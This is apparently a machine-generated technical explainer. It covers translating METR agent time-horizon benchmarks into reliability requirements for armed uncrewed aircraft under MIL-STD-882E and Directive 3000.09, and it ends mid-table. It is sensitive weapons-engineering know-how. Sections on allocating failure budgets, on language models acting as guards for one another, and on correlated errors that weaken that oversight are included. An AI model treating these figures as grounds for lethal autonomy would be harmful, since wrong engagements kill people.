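# Converting AI agent benchmark success rates into mission reliability requirements for weapons

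## What agent benchmarks report and what the conversion has to do

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Researchers score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One widely cited measure is the time horizon, from the AI evaluation group METR. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success, measured by the time a human expert needs.

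Unlike agent benchmarks, reliability requirements for weapons and aircraft set a maximum acceptable probability of failure per mission, per flight hour or per use. The strictest requirements, for the most dangerous failures, allow a probability of about one in a million or less. Anyone who wants an agent to plan for an uncrewed vehicle, or to control one, has to convert the benchmark figure into the terms of the requirement. The two figures differ in size as well as units. A failure rate of one in two is 500,000 times a rate of one in a million.

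In a hypothetical mission, an uncrewed aircraft flies a six-hour patrol during which an agent makes 240 decisions, one every 90 seconds on average. Two of those decisions are about engaging a target. The aircraft must complete the patrol with a probability of 0.90, and at most one patrol in a million may end in an attack on the wrong target. The first requirement is for mission reliability, the probability of completing the mission as intended. The second limits a hazardous failure, meaning one that can cause unintended death, injury or destruction. An aircraft that turns back early fails its mission without hurting anyone, so the first requirement can be much looser than the second.

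### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks.

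METR assigns each task a length, usually by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Typically only about four people attempt a task, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

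The agent then attempts each task several times, starting fresh each time. Kwa and colleagues ran each task about eight times; METR now runs each six times. An automatic scorer marks each run. When the score falls on a scale, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance, so that every run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got a passing score without doing the task.

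Finally, METR fits a success curve to the passes and fails, which gives the agent's probability of success as a function of task length. The curve starts near 100 percent for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. METR (2026) gives the formula for calculating the task length at any success rate from the same curve, and the algebra works even for 99.9999 percent.

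Pass-or-fail scoring also counts all failures the same, but a weapons engineer needs to know how the agent failed. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1, an older OpenAI model, by cause. In 16 the agent gave up too early, and in seven it made an error of reasoning or mental arithmetic. On a patrol, giving up early would usually only make the mission fail, while an error of reasoning about a target could kill someone.

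### The latest figures

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from November 20, 2026, and presents new evaluations of public models. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no success rate or confidence interval for the figure and says the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If the figure is a 50 percent horizon, as METR's headline figures are, it comes to about 40 hours.

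METR's estimates of the 50 percent horizons of two Anthropic models have confidence intervals whose upper ends are more than ten times their lower ends. In December 2025, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks and a benchmark that the best models had nearly exhausted. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

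These intervals come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. They don't account for uncertainty in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by 14 percent. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

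The example mission uses an invented agent with round numbers: a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours. The 40 hours correspond to the working week in Faisal's report. The tenfold gap between the two horizons is wider than the gap Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, so this agent's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

### Three ways to misread a horizon

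The six-hour patrol is a little longer than the agent's 80 percent horizon, but that does not mean the agent should complete it a little less than 80 percent of the time. METR addresses the misreadings behind this inference in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements with a list of common questions.

The hours in a time horizon are METR's measure of a task's difficulty. They count how long the task takes a human, not how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A patrol lasts six hours because the aircraft needs that long to fly it, however skilled the pilot is. Its duration is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and a 40-hour horizon is no evidence that an agent can safely control an aircraft for 40 hours, or even for one.

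METR would count a set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This distinction matters for reliability because an agent that solves 99 percent of one-hour problems scores well on a benchmark, but if its errors are independent, it has only about one chance in 23,000 of getting all 1,000 right.

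The patrol has features of both. Most of the 240 decisions are probably routine, such as holding a course or checking the fuel, and different people could make them with little briefing. But a ship that the agent misidentifies in the first hour may still be mislabeled in the fifth, when the question of engaging it comes up. Treating the patrol as either a single six-hour task or 240 tiny ones would therefore need justification.

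A 50 percent success rate at a given task length could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it can do half of the tasks and not the other half. METR says the truth lies in between, and gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

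For a weapon, the mixture matters more than the average. If an agent always fails a certain kind of patrol, neither trying again nor adding a second copy of the same agent as a backup will help. A perfect record over a handful of runs is also compatible with failure rates that no weapons engineer would accept. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass six runs out of six about 53 percent of the time.

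### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

METR does not report horizons at higher success rates, for practical reasons. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on any broken tasks. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that their data did not allow a confident measurement at a 95 percent success rate.

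Kwa estimated in a January 2026 note that measuring a 99 percent horizon would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite of 228. The tasks need to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind that the agent fails at in use. The share of faulty or wrongly scored tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible because of some defect, no agent could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to put every model's 99 percent horizon at zero.

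METR reads even the 80 percent horizon off a fitted curve instead of measuring it directly. The curve has only two parameters, position and steepness, and all the tasks together determine both. Kwa points out that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, because the curve becomes flatter. The high-reliability end of the curve thus depends partly on how the agent does at tasks it mostly fails.

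METR expects true horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way as those at 50 and 80 percent, but this does not give the horizon for any particular agent. A 99 percent success rate is also still far below what the example mission requires. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 300 tasks produce about three failures, which is already little evidence. At a failure rate of one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tasks to see three failures.

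### Failures per attempt, per hour and per use

A failure probability is the chance that one attempt fails, whether the attempt is a mission, a benchmark task or a single decision. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, or at the next step, given no failure so far. For example, an aircraft's hazard rate in its third hour is the chance that it crashes during that hour, given that it survived the first two.

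If the hazard rate is constant at λ per hour, the probability of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). The example mission requires 0.90 over six hours, which allows a hazard rate of about 0.0176 per hour, or one failure in 57 hours. An aircraft that only just meets this requirement would have a 0.81 probability of getting through a twelve-hour patrol without a failure. For very small probabilities, dividing by the mission length is accurate enough, so one wrong engagement in a million six-hour patrols is one in six million flight hours. These conversions depend on a constant hazard rate, which can't be taken for granted with an agent because its mistakes may cluster at the start or end of a mission.

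An hourly failure rate suits equipment that can break at any moment, such as an engine or a radio link. It suits engagement decisions poorly, because an agent can attack the wrong target only when it is deciding whether to attack. A six-hour patrol with two engagement decisions offers as many chances of a wrong engagement as a twelve-hour patrol with two, while a six-hour patrol with twenty offers ten times as many. The natural unit for these failures is the use, here one engagement decision, and converting a rate per use into a rate per hour requires knowing the number of uses per hour.

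A point on METR's curve is instead a failure probability per task, for software tasks that take humans a given time, and it needs several steps of conversion before anyone can compare it with a requirement. An engineer first states the requirement, including what counts as a failure, how rare it must be, and whether the unit is a mission, an hour or a use. The engineer then divides the permitted failure probability, or failure budget, among the agent's 240 decisions, taking particular care with the two about engagement. The next step is to extend the success curve from 50 and 80 percent to the much lower failure rates that the divided budget requires. The main assumptions to check here are that failures build up during a mission in the way the curve implies and that results on software carry over to an aircraft. Anyone counting on a future model must also ask whether rare failures become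 less frequent as time horizons grow. The result is a prediction, so the last step is to test the agent on the mission itself.

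## What weapon and aircraft standards require

A weapon must fail hazardously many orders of magnitude less often than an agent fails on a benchmark, but the limit on failed missions can be much closer to the benchmark failure rate. At its 80 percent horizon, the example agent fails one task in five. The example mission allows one failed patrol in ten, which is half that rate. Wrong engagements are limited to one patrol in a million, which is 200,000 times lower than one in five. The agent therefore has two reliability requirements, and their allowed failure rates differ by a factor of 100,000. Whether software tasks resemble a patrol is a separate problem.

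The main US military standard on hazards is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. It applies to every kind of defense system, including software, from design to disposal. More specialized standards cover particular dangers, such as a fuze that arms too early. MIL-STD-882 is the most useful starting point for an AI agent because the department's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), cites it as a basis for designing those weapons safely.

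Neither document sets a figure for completing a mission. The requirements for the particular weapon set it, and the right level depends largely on the consequences of failure. If a second aircraft can fly the patrol an hour later, 0.90 may be ample. A system that defends a ship against an incoming missile probably needs a higher figure, because it gets no second attempt.

### When a failed mission is also an accident

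MIL-STD-882 sorts accidents, which it calls mishaps, into four severity categories. The worst, Catastrophic, includes any death, permanent total disability, or loss of $10 million or more. The next, Critical, includes permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in the hospital, and losses between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser harm.

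A wrong engagement that kills someone is Catastrophic. So is the crash of a $10 million aircraft into an empty sea, but turning back early is not a mishap. The example mission allows one patrol in ten to fail, but those failures therefore can't all be crashes. An engineer has to list the ways a patrol can fail and decide which ones cause harm before using either of the mission's two requirements.

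### One in a million of what?

Engineers pair the severity of each possible mishap with a level of probability, and MIL-STD-882 assigns a risk level to the pair. An appendix gives example figures for the probability levels, which are guidance and not mandatory. A Catastrophic mishap gets these risk levels:

| Probability level | Example probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
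| Probable | From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | The hazard no longer exists | None |

Remote covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, while Probable and Occasional each cover a tenfold range. A hazard that could kill never gets a Low rating, even at one in a billion. It leaves the scale only if it is removed, and under the standard, training or warnings cannot do this. On the patrol, removing the hazard would mean something like flying without weapons. Read literally, the definitions count a probability of exactly one in a million as Remote, so the example mission's limit is on the border between Serious and Medium.

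The example probabilities have no fixed unit. The appendix allows a program to count mishaps per missile firing, per flight hour, per mile driven, per year of service or over the life of one item, among other choices. This freedom matters a great deal. Suppose that each patrol aircraft flies 2,000 six-hour patrols in its life, that the fleet has 100 aircraft, and that one patrol in a million ends in a wrong engagement. The same weapon then falls into four different probability levels and three different risk levels:

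| Unit | Probability of a wrong engagement | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 1 in 6 million | Improbable | Medium |
| One patrol | 1 in a million | Remote | Serious |
| One aircraft's life | About 1 in 500 | Occasional | High |
| The whole fleet's life | About 18 in 100 | Frequent | High |

A program manager who wanted a lower rating could get one by choosing a smaller unit. MIL-STD-882 offers some protection against this. Programs must document their numerical definitions and should state the size of the fleet. The standard also describes each level in words, and for a single item those words refer to its whole life. "Improbable", for instance, means so unlikely that one can assume the mishap may not happen in the item's life. Engineers have to rely on these descriptions instead of the figures when no frequency data exist, which could easily be the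 case for a new kind of agent.

### Accepting a higher risk

In MIL-STD-882, one in a million is a boundary between two ratings, and a weapon can exceed it and still enter service. The standard requires a program to eliminate each hazard if it can, and otherwise to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. An official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree before the official accepts the risk.

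If the example aircraft attacked the wrong target once in 10,000 patrols, the risk per patrol would be Serious. The program could try to reduce that risk or ask the responsible official to accept it. So under this standard, the tolerable rate of a hazardous failure is partly a decision about how much risk to take in exchange for a military benefit.

The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk by effectiveness. The most effective is a design that removes the hazard, such as one that lets the agent fly the aircraft but gives it no means of releasing a weapon. The second is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe. The third is an engineered device, such as an interlock that blocks weapon release outside a chosen area, and the fourth is a warning to the operator. Procedures and training, such as an order to watch the agent closely, are last, and a program should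 avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

### How MIL-STD-882 handles software

The standards treat software differently from hardware. The Department of Defense says that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and can't be based on historical data. Most software is specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. They can test a thousand copies of a valve and count how many stick, but this doesn't work for a program because every copy contains the same bugs.

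MIL-STD-882 therefore rates software by how much control it has and how bad the worst result could be. These two ratings give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines the level of rigor, meaning the minimum analysis and testing the program must do. The table shows how the five categories of control apply to the patrol when a failure could kill someone.

| Control category | What the agent might do | Index | Minimum work |
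|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Attack with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect an error and intervene | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Begin an attack that independent safety mechanisms have time to stop | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issue an attack command that a person or another system must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard | 2 | The same, without the code |
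| Influential | Give the operator safety-related information, where avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Neither control nor inform anything that affects safety | 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed this |

Index 4, which requires only safety testing, applies to less severe mishaps. If a failure could kill, adding a mechanism that can stop the agent in time doesn't reduce the required work, because the first two categories have the same index. Requiring a person to approve each attack might move the agent into the third category, but only if the system also has redundant, independent protection. An operator who sees only the agent's own description of a target probably wouldn't provide that protection, because the description would repeat any mistake the agent had made, such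 as identifying a fishing boat as a patrol boat.

A program must still do this work if it buys its agent from a commercial supplier. MIL-STD-882 defines software as instructions and data, and expressly includes commercial products. A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its behavior, seem to fit that definition.

Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, which makes sense when programmers have written the rules that the software follows. But the code that runs a language model mostly multiplies large arrays of numbers, and an engineer could check every line without learning when the model will misidentify a ship. If a program leaves the work required for index 1 unspecified or incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal request to accept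 a High risk. An agent that no one can analyze properly could therefore still be fielded if an official accepts the risk.

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E predates language-model agents. According to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the defense procurement guide AcqNotes, the current version dates to September 2023, and programs must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons as part of the system safety process. Slides presented in 2024 at an event held by the defense industry association NDIA report that a technical working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and they outline a possible successor, MIL-STD-882F.

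### Asking for a number for the agent

MIL-STD-882 applies its probability levels to a mishap, which may have several causes, so it doesn't give a failure rate that an agent must achieve. For example, a wrong engagement might require the agent to misidentify a boat, a sensor to return a poor image and an operator to miss both problems. The standard grades the probability of that whole sequence. It assigns the agent a software criticality index and a list of required tasks.

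When that work reveals a defect, an appendix suggests rating it by the number of independent safeguards that remain. A defect that can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap is a High risk. If one working interlock or human action remains to prevent the mishap, the risk is Serious. With two it is Medium, and with three it is Low. Engineers using this scheme don't have to estimate how often software fails, but it treats all safeguards as equal. An interlock that works 999 times in 1,000 counts the same as an operator who notices half of the agent's errors.

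There is still a case for measuring an agent's failure rate. Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, so its failures depend mainly on which inputs it receives. A language-model agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so a failure probability is a natural way to describe its behavior. Evaluators can also run the agent thousands of times in simulation, which partly answers the objection that no data exist.

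The objection that software is specific to its application still applies, especially to time horizons, because they are measured on other tasks. Failures in simulated patrols would be better evidence, provided the simulation includes the situations that cause trouble in real patrols. It would also be difficult to collect enough failures to draw any conclusion about a one-in-a-million failure probability.

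An engineer can still set a target for the agent by dividing the failure budget among its decisions, after allowing for the errors that guards will catch. The target is useful in design, and MIL-STD-882 ranks representative data above qualitative judgment for assessing how likely a mishap is. But the program must still do the analysis that the criticality index requires, even if the agent's measured failure rate is very low.

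### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If the agent on the patrol can choose a target and attack it, the aircraft is an autonomous weapon, even if an operator can override it. If the agent only finds and ranks possible targets for an operator to choose from, the aircraft is semi-autonomous. The directive covers both kinds but exempts unarmed aircraft.

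The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons sets no numerical threshold for failures. It requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it doesn't specify those levels. It makes the Pentagon's research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for such autonomy. The chief must also oversee the writing of concrete, testable requirements for all the non-AI parts of these weapons. For the AI parts, the chief must instead help write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, which include reliability.

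The Department of Defense also states that minimizing failures doesn't mean never engaging, so an agent can't meet the requirement just by refusing to attack. It may still be cautious, and it must break off an engagement or ask the operator for more input if it can't complete the engagement within the limits its commander intended. In the example mission, up to one patrol in ten may fail, and an agent could use part of that allowance to turn back when it is unsure of a target. This would lower the risk of a wrong engagement, but some patrols would be lost. How much it helps depends on whether the agent is unsure in the cases where it is wrong.

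Two of the directive's definitions make the target harder to meet than the example mission suggests. Unintended engagements include attacks on the right target that do unacceptable collateral damage. Failures include those caused by jamming, decoys and other enemy action, as well as by faulty code or human error. Benchmark tasks don't usually involve an opponent who looks for inputs that fool the agent. A failure rate measured without one could rise sharply once an enemy found a decoy that worked.

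The directive requires hardware and software verification and realistic trials, both during development and under operational conditions. The trials must account for enemies who adapt. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. The standard of proof should match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but the directive doesn't specify a number of trials or a level of statistical confidence.

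After the initial operational tests, changes to the system need enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Replacing the agent's language model with a newer one would surely count as a change. If the new algorithms differ substantially from those the Pentagon approved, the weapon also needs a new senior review. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a program might have to choose between an old agent with a long test record and a more capable one with hardly any.

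In a senior review, three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The reviewers' past decisions might show what failure rates they consider acceptable, but the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

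### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was tight but achievable if the changes were modest.

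The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and wider use of commercial models. It also requires testing and defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it sets no minimum level. A separate provision gives intelligence and defense officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could matter as much to an engineer as the directive, because a threshold is of little use without an agreed way to measure performance against it.

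In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether a 90-day revision allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The revision also came during a dispute over who sets the limits on military use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

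The update was still pending on July 24, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, or whether any new text sets a numerical threshold. Under the 2023 text, a program that wants a figure like the example mission's one in a million has to choose it itself, state its unit and get the responsible officials to accept the remaining risk.

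## Dividing a mission requirement among the agent's decisions

Once a program has chosen figures such as 0.90 and one in a million, an engineer can work out how often the agent may err at each decision. The US military's reliability handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, calls this step allocation. One of its sample requirements, a reliability of at least 0.9 for an airborne fire control system on a six-hour mission, is very close to the example mission.

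The first step is to define failure. The handbook calls for a definition clear enough to prevent "post-test rationalization", in which engineers explain away failures they would rather not count. For the patrol, a completion failure could be any flight that returns early or leaves part of its area unsearched, and a hazardous failure is an attack on the wrong target. A decision counts as an error only if it would cause one of these failures if left uncorrected, so a clumsy turn that wastes a minute doesn't count.

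The engineer next lists the decisions that can cause each kind of failure. Any of the 240 decisions, even a fuel check, could make the patrol fail. Only the two engagement decisions can cause a wrong attack, provided that the agent examines the target afresh each time. If it relies on a label it gave a ship hours earlier, the labeling decision can cause one too.

Then the engineer chooses between a rate per decision and a rate per hour. The choice makes little difference for mission completion if decisions come at a steady pace. For wrong engagements, the engineer must use a rate per decision, because engagement decisions can be concentrated in a small part of the mission. In the handbook's example, the engagement period lasts only 15 minutes of a six-hour mission. Finally, the engineer reserves part of the budget for hardware and communications and divides the rest among the listed decisions.

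### The patrol in numbers

Suppose at first that the aircraft and its radio links never fail, so the agent has the whole failure budget. If each of the 240 decisions has the same probability p of an error that ruins the mission, the patrol succeeds with probability (1 − p)^240. Setting this equal to 0.90 gives p = 1 − 0.90^(1/240), or about 4.4 in 10,000, which is one error in roughly 2,300 decisions. The handbook calls this method equal apportionment and says its main weakness is that it ignores how difficult each part is. Here, identifying a blurred radar contact gets the same error allowance as reading a fuel gauge.

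The allowed error rate per decision also depends on how finely the engineer divides the mission. An agent that acted every ten seconds would make 2,160 decisions in six hours and would be allowed only one error in about 20,000 decisions, although the patrol would be no harder. The allowed rate is therefore useful only when compared with an error rate measured on decisions of the same size.

The arithmetic is simpler for wrong engagements, because when errors are this rare, the chance of at least one is almost exactly the sum of the individual chances. Dividing a limit of one in a million between two decisions allows each an error probability of one in two million. Dividing it among all 240 would allow each only one in 240 million, which is 120 times stricter. That would be right only if every decision, including the fuel checks, could lead to an attack on the wrong target. An engineer can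 avoid much of this strictness by designing the aircraft so that most decisions cannot affect the weapon.

Over 10,000 patrols, an agent exactly at both limits would fail to complete about 1,000 and have about a 1 percent chance of making at least one wrong attack. If it erred on engagement decisions as often as the completion limit allows, and each of those errors led to an attack, it would make about nine wrong attacks over the same patrols. To keep the chance of any wrong attack across all 10,000 patrols to no more than one in a million, a program would have to cut the allowance for each engagement decision to 5 in 100 billion.

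The aircraft and its links can also fail. If there is no data on how often each part fails, equal apportionment gives the aircraft, the links and the agent a reliability of about 0.965 each, which reduces the agent's allowance to about 1.5 errors in 10,000 decisions. Where failure records exist, the handbook offers a method that divides the allowed failure rate in proportion to the rates engineers expect. This is more realistic, but it gives the least reliable part the largest allowance, so a program could relax the agent's target because the agent is unreliable. The wrong-engagement budget must also cover faulty sensors and corrupted messages, which can send a weapon to the wrong place. If those causes account for half the budget, the allowance for each engagement decision is 2.5 errors in 10 million.

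This method works even if the agent's errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several errors happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the errors cluster, they spoil fewer patrols than the budget assumes. Independence does matter when the engineer relies on something else to catch the errors.

### Recovery and guards

An agent that sets a wrong course may notice at the next position check. If it corrects a share r of its errors in time, only the remaining 1 − r count, so the allowed error rate before correction rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Correcting half of the errors doubles the allowed rate, and correcting nine in ten raises it tenfold. For completion, a tenfold increase raises the rate from 4.4 in 10,000 decisions to 4.4 in 1,000, or about one in 230. For engagement decisions, r is probably close to zero because a weapon is hard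 to call back after release.

A guard, meaning a separate check by a person or a device that can stop a wrong action before it takes effect, can help there. The same formula applies. A guard that independently catches 99 percent of wrong attacks lets one in 100 through, so the agent's allowed error rate per engagement decision rises a hundredfold, from one in two million to one in 20,000, which is still demanding.

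A guard will also block some justified attacks. If it blocks 1 percent of them, and a blocked attack counts as a failed patrol, the two engagement decisions use up about a fifth of the completion budget. The allowed failure rate for each of the other 238 decisions then falls from 4.4 to 3.6 in 10,000. This looks like a good trade because the wrong-engagement budget is much harder to meet.

The hundredfold gain depends on the guard catching 99 percent of the wrong attacks that this agent attempts. A guard that catches 99 percent of a random collection of wrong attacks might catch a much smaller share of this agent's, because a fishing boat in fog that the agent mistakes for a target may well look like a target to the guard too.

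### Programs that fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program and comparing the results. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs.

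Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently.

Some pairs of versions failed on the same inputs far more often than others. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them too. Version 20 failed on less than 0.1 percent of inputs overall, so if the failures were independent, it would be expected to get practically all of those 323 right. Version 24 got all of them right, although it failed on 260 other inputs.

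About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the shared ones. The programmers were students, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with other versions.

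In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Among 48 programs that passed the entry tests, they counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They also found 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, though one program had produced more than half of the failures before voting.

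### Language models as guards for each other

Unlike those programs, which were fixed once written, an agent on patrol makes a new judgment each time. The cheapest guard would be a second language model, and several studies have measured how often such models err together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 percent agreement among failing models on questions about Colombian law. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the agent and its guard might therefore leave fewer errors to catch, but the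 guard might catch a smaller share of them.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance on whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. Item difficulty, measured by disagreement among human annotators, explained only a minor part of the shortfall.

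In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether taking the second model from a different family reduces shared errors. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 percent to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

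Their formula for joint errors explains this result and also suggests that it may not apply to the patrol. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint error rate if the agent and guard err independently. In the experiment it made up about half of the joint errors, because the models erred often, and lowering the correlation can't reduce that half. On the patrol, an agent error rate of one in 20,000 and a guard error rate of one in 100 make the first term 5 in 10 million, which equals the budget. A correlation of 0.01 would add about 7 in a million and make the joint rate 15 times too high. The correlation can't exceed about 0.07 at these error rates, because at that value the guard already misses every error the agent makes. The correlations of 0.26 and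 0.36 therefore can't carry over to the patrol, but a guard that differs from the agent could help much more against rare errors than it did in the experiment.

### When a tenth of the errors escape both

Nuclear engineers developed a simpler way to handle dependence between human actions. In THERP, a 1983 method for estimating human error, the chance that a second action fails after the first has failed is a + (1 − a)k, where k is the second action's ordinary failure probability and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1.

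For the patrol, k is the guard's 1 percent miss rate. If a is a tenth, the guard is bound to miss 10 percent of the agent's wrong attacks and misses 1 percent of the rest, or 10.9 percent in total. The agent's allowance then grows only about ninefold, to one error in 218,000 engagement decisions. The last column of the table shows the result if the engineer has assumed independence and accepted an agent that errs once in 20,000 engagement decisions.

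| Degree of dependence | Wrong attacks the guard misses | Agent's allowance per engagement decision | Wrong engagements per million patrols with the 1-in-20,000 agent |
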